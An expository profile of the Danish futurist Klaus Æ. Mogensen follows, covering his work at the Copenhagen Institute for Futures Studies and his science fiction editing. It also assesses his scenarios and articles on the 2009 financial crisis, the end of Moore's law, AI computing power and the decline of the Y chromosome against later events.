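# The career and writing of Klaus Æ. Mogensen, Danish futurist

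## Education, career and fiction writing

Klaus Æ. Mogensen is a Danish futurist and science writer. He joined the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (Instituttet for Fremtidsforskning) in 2001, where he studies how advances in science and technology change society. Twenty-five years later, some of the futures he wrote about early on should have arrived or visibly failed to, which is the main reason to examine his writing closely.

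There is little public information about Mogensen. Most of it comes from the Institute, which has an interest in presenting its people well. Much of the rest comes from Fantasticon, an annual Danish science fiction and fantasy convention.

### The Institute

The Institute is a think tank in Copenhagen that studies the future and helps others plan for it. Thorkil Kristensen, a professor, initiated its founding in 1969 and ran it for most of its first two decades. He had been Denmark's finance minister and then Secretary-General of the OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Institute is an association of organisations and individuals, and isn't part of any university or government body. It had 24 employees in 2020.

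The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies describes itself on its page *The Institute* as a non-profit that puts all its profits into further research and non-profit projects. It sells scenario-planning projects, strategic advice, talks and courses, and publishes the quarterly FARSIGHT, the successor to Scenario, a magazine it launched in 2010. Its customers have long included large organisations. The conference DesignThinkers, introducing Rolf Jensen, who directed the Institute from 1988 to 2000, said it advised over 100 international companies and government agencies.

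The Institute argues that it can work objectively because it is independent of commercial and political interests. That independence is easy to accept for its ownership and use of profits, but less so for its choice of topics, since it earns money from clients and so has some reason to study what they will pay for.

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies practises futures studies. Its report *Using The Future* (2025), which includes a glossary for newcomers, defines the field as the systematic, interdisciplinary exploration of possible, probable and preferred futures, along with the myths and worldviews that underlie them. A futurist is supposed to distinguish between what could happen, what is likely to happen and what people want to happen. The glossary also cites the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who describes alternative futures as a dance between structure (the weight of history)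 and agency (people's capacity to influence what comes).

The futurist starts with megatrends, which are broad, relatively stable developments that no single person or government controls. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (2024) gives growing migration and new communications technology as examples. The futurist then identifies uncertainties, which mostly concern human decisions and could go several ways. Combining different outcomes for the uncertainties with the same megatrends produces different futures, and the client then asks what each would demand. The method reflects the view, summed up in the Institute's *Foresight & Futures Capabilities*, that there are many possible futures and no single one to extrapolate from the present. The approach is older than the Institute. Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, set out its assumptions in the 1960s in *The Year 2000*,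 and Pierre Wack later adapted them for business planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a written description of one of those possible futures. People easily mistake scenarios for predictions. In *Navigating Tomorrow's World*, an ITONICS podcast episode, the Institute's chief executive Daria Krivonos recalls working with colleagues in risk on a scenario in which a large container ship gets stuck in the Suez Canal and blocks a major trade route. When she took the analysis to colleagues in shipping, they soon asked whether she had ever been on a ship, but years later a ship did block the canal.

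A forecast on the same subject would have read something like "a ship will block the canal within ten years", or "there is a 10 per cent chance of a blockage in any given year". Events can show whether the first forecast was right. One blockage neither confirms nor refutes the second, so it takes a long run of years, or many similar forecasts, to show whether the forecaster's percentages are accurate.

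A scenario has no date or probability, so neither the blockage nor decades of clear passage could show whether Krivonos was right. The exercise was meant to get people in shipping to work out beforehand what they would do. By that measure, a conversation about who had been on a ship was a poor result, however well the story matched the later news.

Nobody can mark a set of scenarios right or wrong, and if a futurist writes four, one will usually look prescient. But futurists also include forecasts in their texts, with a year, a percentage or an unqualified "will", and readers can check those.

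### From physics to the Institute

The fullest account of Mogensen's career is *Klaus Æ. Mogensen*, an undated three-paragraph staff biography from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. He has a bachelor's degree in physics and astronomy from the University of Copenhagen. He then worked in several sectors, including three years as a professional writer and translator, before joining the Institute in 2001. The biography omits the year of his degree and the names of his earlier employers.

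Project Runeberg's *Klaus Æ. Mogensen* (2001), an entry in an online catalogue of Nordic authors, is an outside source from around the time of the change. Dated January 2001, it describes him simply as a Danish writer whose first novel came out in 1998. His three years of writing and translating may have run from that novel to the new job, but the Institute does not date them.

None of his published biographies explains why he turned to futures studies. His degree fit in at the Institute, which recruits from many disciplines, including astrophysics and literature.

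Mogensen arrived at the Institute during a change of leadership. Jensen, whose book *The Dream Society* was an international bestseller, had left in 2000, and Johan Peter Paludan took over in 2001. Mogensen later edited and was the main writer of *Creative Man* (2004), co-wrote *Modkultur* (2011), and became a regular co-writer of the Scenario Reports, the Institute's series of long reports on single themes.

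Besides writing for the Institute, Mogensen has given talks across Europe and in Brazil and Russia, and he contributes to projects for what the Institute calls "major global companies and organisations". It does not name the clients or events, or give any dates. Advisers often keep their clients' names private, but without these details outsiders can examine only his published writing, and cannot judge how much of his time the client work took or what came of it.

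### Titles and dates

The biography describes Mogensen as "an experienced futurist". The Institute's accompanying staff list gives his title as Associated Partner, while several colleagues are listed as "Senior Advisor & Futurist".

Mogensen's title has also stayed the same. He is an Associated Partner on three undated staff lists from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. The one on the Institute's foresight page is evidently newer than the first, since several colleagues have moved up from "Head of" a field to "Director". The third accompanies *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, the announcement of a discussion in which he did not take part.

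It is less clear what an Associated Partner does. The title evidently covers people whose main job is elsewhere. Matt Klein, another Associated Partner, is head of foresight at the online forum company Reddit, according to an advertisement for his masterclass on the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' home page, *We help people and organisations imagine, work with, and shape their future*. Klein's example doesn't establish whether Mogensen is an employee, a freelancer or something in between.

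The staff biography also needs some care because it is old. It still describes Mogensen as science editor and writer at *Scenario*, a magazine that FARSIGHT has replaced. The latest date in the text is 2011, the year of *Modkultur*, so it most likely dates from between that year and the end of *Scenario* and has not been revised since. Its age doesn't weaken what it says about his past, such as the degree and his entry in 2001, but its account of his current work is evidence only of what he did when it was written.

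Fantasticon's *Program items*, from the 2022 convention, states that Mogensen had been a futurist for more than 20 years, which is consistent with the 2001 date, and that he had co-written two books and more than 300 articles for Scenario. Convention guests commonly supply their own biographies, though, so this may well be his own account and not independent confirmation of his employer's.

### Fiction and *Himmelskibet*

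Before he became a futurist, Mogensen wrote *Dimensionspiraterne* ("The Dimension Pirates"), a science fiction novel for young readers. The Danish publisher Klim published it in 1998, according to Project Runeberg. He later published a short story collection, *Ud af Normalrummet* ("Out of Normal Space"). Fantasticon named it in 2022 without a publisher or year, and the Institute mentions a collection without giving its title. He has also published numerous stories in Danish magazines and anthologies over several decades.

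The Institute lists Mogensen's science fiction and fantasy activities under the heading "Fun Fact About Klaus". *Guests on programing*, Fantasticon's 2024 guest list, credits him with 40 years of involvement in the two genres. He would therefore have started around 1984, about 17 years before he joined the Institute.

Much of that involvement has been editing. The Institute calls him the main editor of *Himmelskibet* ("The Sky Ship"), a magazine for science fiction, fantasy and related genres. Fantasticon's 2025 guest list described him as an editor of magazines, "senest" (most recently) of *Himmelskibet*, which leaves it unclear whether he still holds the post. He has not been the magazine's only editor, since the same list describes another guest, Thomas Winther, as a former editor and reviewer there.

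*Himmelskibet* printed both reviews and fiction. One of its stories, Jannik Landt Fogt's debut "2060: Organisatorisk borgerskab" ("2060: Organizational Citizenship"), won the Niels Klim Award, a Danish prize for shorter science fiction, in September 2020. File 770's *2020 Niels Klim Award* (2020) places the story in issue 57 of the magazine, and Locus' *Niels Klim Award 2019* (2020) dates that issue to the summer of 2019. Without dates for Mogensen's editorship, it is unclear whether he chose the story.

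The Institute, his employer, ranks him among Denmark's foremost scholars of science fiction and fantasy literature. The organisers of the Fantasticon convention were more modest in their 2022 programme, which introduced Mogensen as a long-time editor of fanzines (magazines that fans make for other fans) and a fan writer who sometimes writes stories. They credited Niels Dalgaard, who holds a doctorate in Nordic literature and edits the magazine *Proxima*, with extensive research on the genre in Denmark. Mogensen may know the literature as well as anyone, but the biographies describe him as an editor, writer and speaker and mention no academic work.

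Mogensen, who has a degree in astronomy, gave a talk called "Colonizing the Solar System" at Eurocon 2007, the European science fiction convention, which Copenhagen hosted that year. He has attended Fantasticon since it became an annual event in the 2000s. In 2022 he chaired a panel there on how the world looks to a monster, and held a conversation titled "To boomers taler ud" ("Two boomers speak out") with Flemming R.P. Rasch, a former teacher and fellow veteran of Danish fandom. In 2025 he sat on a panel about dragons, and the convention's printed programme, Fantasticon (2025), also lists a reading by him.

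The convention's organisers reported in 2022 that Mogensen was finishing a second novel, and in 2024 and 2025 that he was working on it.

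## Books and reports written at the Institute

Mogensen wrote much of his longer non-fiction with co-authors. The credits in the Institute's books and reports seldom show who wrote which part, so it is often hard to tell how far they reflect his own thinking.

### *Creative Man* and *The Dream Society*

*Creative Man* is the book most closely tied to Mogensen. His staff biography from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies credits him as editor and main writer and dates the book to 2004. However, the preface to the free English edition, dated summer 2006, describes it as a cooperative effort by many employees. The original probably appeared in 2004 and the English edition in 2006.

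Both accounts of the authorship can be right. Someone who edits a book and writes most of it has considerable influence over how it presents its argument, even when colleagues supplied the ideas. Mogensen can fairly take credit for the editing and most of the writing, but it would be unsafe to attribute any single idea in the book to him alone. The biography does not summarise the book's argument.

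One of the listed contributors is Rolf Jensen, the Institute's former director, who had worked there as a futurist since 1983, according to DesignThinkers. His own book, *The Dream Society*, had already described what kind of society might come next. According to Nordic Labour Journal's *The Dream Society*, the book began when a client asked Jensen what would follow the information society and he had no answer. He assured the client that the information society wouldn't disappear that quickly, then started work on a reply. That work eventually occupied large parts of the Institute, so the book was something of a group product too, although it carries only Jensen's name.

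Jensen argued that companies can no longer compete on price and quality alone, and that their goods need a story. He reasoned that once people can satisfy most of their basic needs, they turn their attention to less basic ones, as he told The Independent in *You've got the brains, but have you got the touch?* His evidence included shoppers who pay extra for a product made in a costlier, more labour-intensive way because they like the story of animal ethics and country life that comes with it. He concluded that the first "post-materialistic" age was about to begin, and that society and the economy would change fundamentally.

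The example is better evidence for the claim about selling than for the claim about society. A shopper who pays more for a good with a story attached is still buying a good, and may buy as many as before. Jensen also overstated the claim about selling. Many companies now sell through stories, but the airline Ryanair and the supermarket chain Lidl grew very large mainly by being cheap.

Jensen is listed as a contributor to *Creative Man*, which connects it to this earlier thesis but doesn't show how much of the thesis Mogensen and the other contributors accepted.

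### *Modkultur*

Mogensen wrote *Modkultur – fra underground til bundlinje* (2011) with Katrine K. Pedersen. The title means "Counterculture, from underground to bottom line", which suggests the book is about how businesses adopt ideas and styles that began in opposition to them. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies gives only the title, year and co-author, not who wrote which parts.

Mogensen had co-written an Institute report on the subject two years earlier. It identified four protest movements that the financial crisis might strengthen. The Institute invited readers to write an article about other social movements the crisis could produce and promised to publish the best one.

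### Four futures for the financial crisis

In *Opportunities in crisis*, Bengtsen, Bjerre and colleagues (2009) tried to work out how long the worst global downturn since the 1930s would last and what companies should do about it. The report appeared in March 2009 in a quarterly series reserved for the Institute's members, but the business committee of the Danish parliament filed a copy among its public papers. Jeffrey Saunders led the project. Mogensen is one of nine authors, and the list doesn't credit him with a chapter.

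The paper begins with earlier banking crises. Japan's government waited years before cutting interest rates and helping its banks. The banks were then paralysed for almost a decade, at a cost of 19 per cent of GDP. In 1992, Sweden faced a bank run and a currency crisis, and a quarter of its financial system was insolvent. Its government quickly guaranteed deposits and put in capital, and the stock market was growing again within a year.

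For a sense of scale, they cited averages that the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had calculated from five earlier crises. House prices fell by about 35 per cent over six years, unemployment rose by 7 percentage points over four, output dropped by 9 per cent and government debt grew by 86 per cent.

Averages like these give one expected path, so Bengtsen and colleagues picked two uncertainties to produce several. The first was whether the world economy still had long-term sources of growth or was running into limits such as ageing populations, scarce raw materials, a lack of technological breakthroughs and a turn against globalisation. The second was whether adjustment would take about one year or about three, which depended on the kind of crisis. Low interest rates, public spending and bank rescues would work in an unusually deep but ordinary recession, but not in a crisis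 of the financial system itself, where governments would have to invent new ways of steering the economy.

Two answers to each question make four combinations, and the authors wrote up each one as a history told from the beginning of 2014. A table set the four side by side, and these are some of its rows:

| | A serious hangover | New world order | Global capitalism's checkmate | Sustainable new growth |
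|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Cause of the crisis | Short-term imbalances | Western crisis made worse by ageing | Lack of global regulation | Limits to growth |
| Crisis turns | 2010 | 2010 | 2012 | 2012 |
| Growth in 2012 | Positive | None in the West | None worldwide | Positive |
| House prices stabilise | End of 2009 | Mid-2010 | 2012, only with intervention | 2012 |
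| Government bond crisis | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deflation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Global power | Unchanged | Shifts further east | Regions turn inward | EU grows stronger |

None of the four scenarios matches what happened. The American recession ended in June 2009, earlier than in any of them, but American house prices kept falling until early 2012, as in the two slow scenarios. China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy in 2010, which fits "New world order". In May 2010 Greece needed a rescue because it could no longer borrow at an affordable interest rate, and Ireland and Portugal soon followed. A government bond crisis appears only in "Global capitalism's checkmate", where it comes with deflation and a world economy that has stopped growing, whereas the actual crisis came when the world economy was growing again.

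This weakness comes more from the method than from the authors' judgement. Two yes-or-no questions are easy to work with, but they require a dozen separate developments to be grouped into four fixed combinations. A Danish exporter who prepared for "A serious hangover" would have been ready for a quick American recovery but not for the euro crisis. But an exporter who read all four scenarios would have been alerted to a possible government bond crisis more than a year before the Greek rescue.

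The scenario "A serious hangover" gives the most dates. In it, share prices rise markedly from the second half of 2009, European growth is negative in 2009 and 2010, and growth returns to full strength in 2011. Share prices actually began to recover in March 2009, the month of publication. The European economy grew by about 2 per cent in 2010, and the euro area slid back into recession towards the end of 2011. In the scenario, Denmark also abolishes its top rate of income tax, but Danish politicians abolished the middle bracket instead.

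It would be unfair to count these as failed forecasts, since they appeared alongside three other futures. But Saunders's introduction obscures the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. Saunders quotes the investor Hugh Hendry, who said that people who claim to know the next twelve months are either fools or liars, then promises a few lines later that scenarios can answer how long the crisis will last. The four scenarios don't answer this, because they give incompatible answers with no probabilities.

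One statement outside the scenarios comes closer to a forecast: that US government debt could easily exceed 19,120 billion dollars, in 2008 prices, by the time the crisis was over. This figure came from applying Reinhart and Rogoff's average to the United States. The debt passed 19 trillion dollars in early 2016, more than six years after the recession ended and in dollars that bought less than those of 2008. "Could easily" and "when the crisis is over" are too vague to call the statement right or wrong, but the debt did rise, though more slowly than suggested.

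### Ways out, and *Anarconomy*

Bengtsen and colleagues also described three possible responses by society. "Big Mother" meant nationalisation, surveillance and control, especially of the financial sector. "Simple Living" meant that people would measure prosperity less by what they own, an idea similar to Jensen's. "Open Society" meant new ways to create value and wealth without economic growth.

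*Anarconomy*, an essay from the Institute about an economy built on freely shared knowledge, discusses an idea close to "Open Society". Aaron Presnall reviewed it for the website MediaShift and attributed it to the Institute without naming an individual author, so his review doesn't show whether Mogensen contributed to it. The review is still a rare outside judgement of the Institute's work on technology from those years.

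Presnall (2010), in *‘Anarconomy’ and the News Industry*, praised the essay for assembling the arguments for treating knowledge as a public good, but complained that it used straw men to belittle intellectual property. He also thought the "anarchy" of the title was fairly orderly, since open-source communities have their own rules and gatekeepers. The rules include copyleft licences, which let anyone copy and change a work if they pass on the same freedom. The gatekeepers can be harsh with new ideas that conflict with community standards.

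Presnall's more serious objection concerned definitions. Most people can agree that knowledge should be open while a service built on it may cost money. By Presnall's account, the Institute went further and held that any "intellectual commodity" is a public good and should be free, without making clear how such a commodity differs from knowledge. The distinction matters to newspapers, which may charge for journalism if it is a service but would need another source of income if it is knowledge, or becomes knowledge after a while. Presnall also pointed out that calling something a public good doesn't decide who should manage it, since governments have centuries of experience in regulating monopolies.

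He did find one idea in the essay useful, namely that absolute positions for private property or for open source lead nowhere and that society needs both.

### The Scenario Reports

Mogensen regularly co-wrote the Scenario Reports, a later quarterly series. He is named in No. 3, *Using the Future*, whose glossary defines futures studies. The Institute published it in December 2020, and the copy dated 2025 is a later online posting. If the numbering began with the series and the issues came out on schedule, the series started in 2020, so the biography that mentions it was written in 2020 or later.

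A full list of his reports is harder to establish. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Futures Membership* page offers paying members more than 75 reports, magazines and other publications but does not name their authors.

Mogensen is again one of nine writers in *Using the Future*. Nicklas Larsen led the project, Casper S. Petersen edited it, and Adam Vigdor Gordon of Aarhus University contributed a guest article on strategy. The credits don't list which parts Mogensen wrote.

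The subject is the work of futurists, and the argument in the first half starts from interdependence. When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, Kenyan flower workers lost their jobs because the flowers couldn't reach Europe, and Nissan stopped making some models in Japan because it lacked parts. An organisation that watches only its own sector will miss shocks like that. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies doesn't think classical planning helps much either, because it relies on predictability. The Institute therefore recommends that organisations work through several futures, as the members' report did in 2009.

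Companies should also consider wild cards, unlikely events with large consequences. The classic examples are pandemics and financial crises. A company should ask whether its strategy would survive such events rather than try to predict them.

The case for planning against shocks is strong, but the evidence that foresight work makes the difference is weaker. The writers mention the camera company Kodak and the video rental chain Blockbuster as firms that long-term trends caught unaware. Their failures show that being caught out is expensive, but to learn whether scenarios would have saved either company, one would have to compare similar firms that did and didn't use them.

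The writers proposed that futurists combine human thinking and sense-making with the analytical power of artificial intelligence, which they expected to make the work more efficient and allow deeper intelligence-gathering. They also hoped that new technology would help present futures to clients more vividly. A separate example shows well what a scenario can add to a technology forecast. The writers asked readers to imagine cities full of shared self-driving cars, and then to fill in what the picture leaves out, such as the roads and digital systems the cars would need and whether people would agree to ride with strangers.

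The second half argued that ordinary citizens should take part in this work, and here it cited actual cases. In Hawaii in the 1970s, more than 2,000 residents joined a yearlong project on what the islands should be like in 2000, which led among other things to a research centre for futures studies. In the Japanese city of Suita, some participants in workshops on energy played the part of future generations. They proposed more active policies that would burden people living now, and the present generation supported the results. This is evidence that role-play changes what people will propose and accept in a workshop, but it does not yet show that a city will fund such policies.

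The writers were less careful with their evidence for a "decline in imagination". They cited a Washington Post survey of news sources that found five mentions of "dystopia" or "dystopian" in 1985 and 25,078 in 2018. Such a count also grows when there are more articles to search, and people who read and write about dystopias are imagining futures.

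## Articles for Scenario and FARSIGHT

The magazine articles that carry Mogensen's name alone are better evidence of his own thinking than the books and reports he co-wrote. There should be many, since Fantasticon credited him in 2022 with more than 300 articles for Scenario. But the Institute keeps back issues in an archive for paying members, and few of his articles are free to read.

### The magazines and the pink pages

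Morten Grønborg founded Scenario at the Institute in 2010. He was still editor-in-chief when he was interviewed for Totally Dublin's *Magnified* (2018), and by then Scenario came out every two months and a printed copy cost 20 euros. According to It's Nice That's *Scenario is the magazine about trends, visions and possible futures* (2018), he worked closely with Mogensen and the designer Sigrun Gudbrandsdottir to create it. The article calls Mogensen an astrophysicist, though his only known degree is a bachelor's.

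Grønborg named Mogensen as Science & Technology Editor in Stack's *Scenario issue 02:2018* (2018), one of a core team of four who worked with the Institute's futurists and outside writers. The contents page of Scenario's *The Sci-Fi Issue* (2014) describes him as regularly managing the "pink pages" about science and technology. In that issue, the pink pages probably included a technology column, a page on whether biofuel is good or bad and two pages of science news, which come just before an article by Mogensen. Short items like these would help explain the figure of 300 articles, about five an issue over 63 issues.

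Totally Dublin asked Grønborg whether Scenario had ever been early to a trend. He said it had covered self-driving cars and the sharing economy long before the mainstream media, and ethics in artificial intelligence (AI) long before the public debate. He added that it had presented "Oil below 50" as a plausible scenario years before the price fell that far. An editor asked this will naturally remember the successes, and Grønborg mentioned no misses and gave no issue numbers. He also did not say which of these articles, if any, Mogensen wrote.

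Scenario was still being published in October 2020, when Stack's *What if your pet never had to die?* (2020) reviewed an issue. By October 2022 the Institute had replaced it with FARSIGHT, which mixes analyses by the Institute's futurists with features and interviews by freelance journalists. A FARSIGHT listing shows that new articles were still appearing in September 2026.

### "Hi-tech democracy"

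Mogensen's article in the 2014 science fiction issue was at most three pages long. Scenario's contents page summarises it as a look at how modern technology might update and improve democracy, and lists five alternatives to representative democracy.

In a direct democracy, citizens vote on the laws themselves, as the Swiss do in referendums. Liquid democracy has no set elections. In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) explains that everyone has a vote on everything, which they can cast themselves or lend to a proxy. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the aim as coming close to direct democracy while allowing for people's limited time and attention.

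Demarchy is government by people chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. Courts pick juries this way, and the ancient Greeks and some cities in Renaissance Italy used it to fill major political offices. In the modern version Schneier describes, a few hundred people who represent the population spend some weeks listening to experts and debating, then decide on matters such as a budget or environmental rules. A meritocracy gives power to those who have shown the most ability. The last option on Mogensen's list was to let intelligent computers make rational decisions for people.

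Technology would help some of these much more than others. Online voting makes direct democracy cheaper to run, but it doesn't give people more time to read draft laws. Proxies solve that problem, but a few popular people could collect a great many votes. A lottery hardly needs technology; the Athenians ran theirs with a slotted stone. Computers might be very good at finding the best way to reach a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal first, and much of politics is disagreement about goals.

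It is unclear whether Mogensen made any of these points or which option, if any, he preferred. The words "updated and improved" suggest he thought technology could help, though an editor may have written them.

### "The End of Moore's Law"

FARSIGHT's *The End of Moore's Law* is the most technical of Mogensen's free articles. It has no byline, but a FARSIGHT listing credits it to Mogensen and dates it 20 October 2022. It had already appeared in issue 63 of Scenario, which probably came out in 2020 or 2021, since the magazine published six issues a year.

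Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Mogensen calls this the original definition, although Gordon Moore first wrote in 1965 of a doubling every year and changed it to two years in 1975. Others, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, restated the law as growth in the calculations per second that a given sum of money buys. Mogensen points out that this version can still apply when the technology changes. It can cover machines older than the integrated circuit, and might cover whatever comes after silicon.

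His case that the growth is ending rests on a few rates. At a yearly growth rate *g*, performance doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years and grows a thousandfold in ln 1000 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives:

| | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single processor cores, 1986–2001 | 52% | 1.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Single processor cores, 2018 | 3.5% | 20 years | 201 years |
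| Top supercomputers, earlier rate | 80% | 1.2 years | 11.8 years |
| Top supercomputers, when he wrote | 40% | 2.1 years | 20.5 years |

Mogensen says supercomputers took 20 years to achieve one thousandfold gain and 11 years to achieve the other. The second figure should be nearly 12, but the slowdown is as large as he says.

He attributes it mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power use per unit of area stays about the same as its transistors shrink. A transistor's power use is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*, capacitance and voltage both fall by *k* and the clock can run *k* times faster, so the power falls by *k*². The transistor's area also falls by *k*², so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before.

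This rule broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage without letting current leak through switched-off transistors. Mogensen attributes its end to the physical limit on how small transistors can get, but they kept shrinking for years afterwards. He is right about the practical result, though. Extra transistors now use extra power, and a faster clock makes a laptop too hot to use on a lap.

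Manufacturers responded by putting several cores, in effect separate processors, on each chip. Mogensen warns that doubling the cores doesn't double the speed, because parts of a program have to wait for results from other parts. The computer architect Gene Amdahl had made the same point in 1967, and it has since become a formula. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, *n* cores finish all of it 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one core. When *p* is 90 per cent, eight cores are 4.7 times as fast as one, and no number of cores can be more than ten times as fast.

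Mogensen then discusses ways around the problem. Manufacturers already stack memory cells 128 or more layers deep in storage chips, but working memory is harder to stack because nearly all of it is powered all the time. Superconducting and quantum computers need extreme cold, so they can't be used as desktop or pocket devices. AI might also design better chips by letting designs compete and mutate over thousands of generations until one emerges that no human would have thought of. Something like this has since happened on a small scale. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system built on language models, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's upcoming AI chips.

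The solution he takes most seriously is to move the work to other computers. In cloud computing, a phone or laptop sends demanding tasks to large central computers, which are easier to power and cool. But distance adds delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 3 milliseconds to reach a server 300 kilometres away and return, and in that time a 3-gigahertz processor goes through nine million clock cycles. Edge computing reduces the delay by placing the computers near the user. Mogensen thinks the many small devices of the Internet of Things will require this.

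Finally, he asks how much speed people need. He writes that a five-year-old computer can do most of what its owner wants, and that few people will want sharper screens than the best ones on sale. He concludes that personal devices may soon stop getting faster because nobody needs them to.

Mogensen thought the Internet of Things might become the main user of 5G mobile networks, with 4G remaining sufficient for most people's phones. Phones make up most 5G connections, while most connected sensors and meters use older or simpler networks. He may still have been right that 4G was sufficient, since new phones come with 5G whether or not their buyers need it. He also expected personal devices to be capable of realistic virtual reality "in a decade or so", which means by about 2031, though whether that proves correct will depend partly on what counts as "realistic".

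The conclusion has held up less well. Manufacturers have kept making phones and laptops faster, and AI has given some owners a reason to want the extra speed. When Apple introduced its AI features in 2024, the year-old standard iPhone 15 couldn't run them.

### Processing power and AI

Mogensen's one exception to his warning about parallel work is "very specialised tasks like graphics". A graphics processing unit (GPU) updates many parts of the screen at once, but he adds that the gains stop once the screen is as sharp as anyone needs.

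That was already out of date when Scenario printed it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a leading image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards. Training such a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry of the result independently of the others, so *p* in Amdahl's formula is very close to 1. Neural networks also have no equivalent of a screen that is sharp enough, because developers can always make the network larger or train it on more data.

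In Mogensen's defence, he was writing mainly about personal computers, where most programs still gain little from many cores, and training neural networks was a specialised task too. But he discusses both GPUs and AI in the article without connecting them, and training neural networks later became one of the main reasons for building large computers.

The omission matters for his clearest statement on AI. He writes that creating AI that can handle most human tasks, or at least those people are comfortable handing over, is "probably more a question of design than of processing power".

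The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes four to five years, compared with more than 20 for the supercomputers in Mogensen's article. Developers achieved this mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer, as the chips themselves improved much more slowly. The slowdown he described was therefore real but did little to hold AI back.

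Design also improved quickly. The think tank CFG estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so developers can get the same result a year later with a third of the computation. If computation grows 4.5-fold in the same period, the combined gain is 13.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of this gain and computation for 58 per cent. By this measure, Mogensen was wrong to rank design ahead of computation, though the difference is small.

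The split is rough. It may overstate the contribution of design, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some of the improvements help only in very large models. It may also understate that contribution, because it leaves out changes that gave models new abilities instead of making existing ones more efficient. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and faster chips alone probably would not have produced anything similar. Training models to reason at length before they answer was another advance in design, but it made processing power more important because, as CFG notes, models give better results when they use more computation on each answer.

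Investors have bet heavily on processing power. In early 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend half a trillion dollars on data centres through a project called Stargate. They may be building too much, and much of the capacity will serve users instead of training new models. Even so, companies would probably not order so many chips if they believed design was the main obstacle.

Mogensen's sentence comes in a passage about how much computing power a typical user needs, so he may only have meant that slow phones and laptops wouldn't hold back AI. That has largely turned out to be true, since most people use AI that runs in distant data centres, as his remarks on cloud computing would suggest.

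The sentence also comes close to describing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations within about ten years. Mogensen was writing in the middle of that change, but he gave no year for such an AI, so nobody can judge whether he was early or late. Others did give timeframes. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, as saying in 2023 that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

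No article or set of scenarios by Mogensen on AGI has turned up. The Institute surveyed its network of foresight practitioners on the subject, then asked three experts to discuss the answers: Bugge Holm Hansen and Sofie Hvitved of its own staff, and David Jonker of the software company SAP. AI scenarios can age quickly. In 2023 British government officials developed a set for 2030, which they published in April 2025, and they have since produced an updated set to keep pace with the technology, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*.

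### "Men – A Dying Breed"

On 27 December 2022, two months after the article on chips, FARSIGHT published a short piece by Mogensen on the disappearance of men. The byline and date again come from a FARSIGHT listing.

Mogensen's FARSIGHT article *Men – A Dying Breed* discusses the possible disappearance of the Y chromosome, which carries SRY, the gene that starts male development. Most of the Y can't swap DNA with a matching partner, as other chromosomes do, so damage to its genes tends to build up. Mogensen writes that the Y had more than a thousand genes 150 to 200 million years ago and has 55 now. He reasons that if the decline continues at this pace, the chromosome will be gone in about 10 million years.

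The arithmetic is correct: a loss of 945 genes over that period is about five or six every million years, and at that rate the last 55 would be gone in 9 to 12 million years. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the Y loses the same number of genes every million years. If it instead loses a constant share of its remaining genes, it would last more than 200 million years by the same figures. Mogensen considers only the opposite possibility, that the loss speeds up as the chromosome shrinks.

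Geneticists disagree about whether the Y chromosome will disappear. The Australian geneticist Jenny Graves thinks it eventually will, even if it sometimes lasts longer than expected, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Melissa Wilson, then a researcher at Penn State University, argued in ABC News' *Will Chromosome Y Go Bye-Bye?* that if men can lose a gene and stay fertile, the gene isn't essential and will eventually be lost.

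The geneticist David Page objected in the same article that the Y also gains genes, some of which aren't even on the X, and that men who lose those genes don't pass on the loss. The remaining genes may be the ones men can't do without. In 2012, Page's laboratory compared humans with rhesus macaques and found that the human Y had lost only one of its ancestral genes in 25 million years, which is strong evidence against a steady decline. Mogensen doesn't mention the dispute in his article, which appeared ten years after that study.

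Japanese spiny rats and some mole voles have already lost the Y chromosome and still breed, because genes on other chromosomes have taken over its role. Mogensen thinks the same may well happen in humans, so humanity could survive without men as we know them. He also imagines different replacements evolving in different parts of the world, or on different planets, until humanity has one kind of female and several kinds of male, some of them hermaphrodites.

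The Conversation's *Sex, genes, the Y chromosome and the future of men* also raises the possibility of several new sex-determining genes. People with a new system would have trouble breeding with people who still had the old one, since their children would probably be intersex or infertile. The groups would then become separate species, each with its own males and females. Mogensen allows for separate species too, but thinks they would probably share the same kind of female because the X chromosome shows no sign of decay. He offers the whole idea as speculation, perhaps for science fiction stories.
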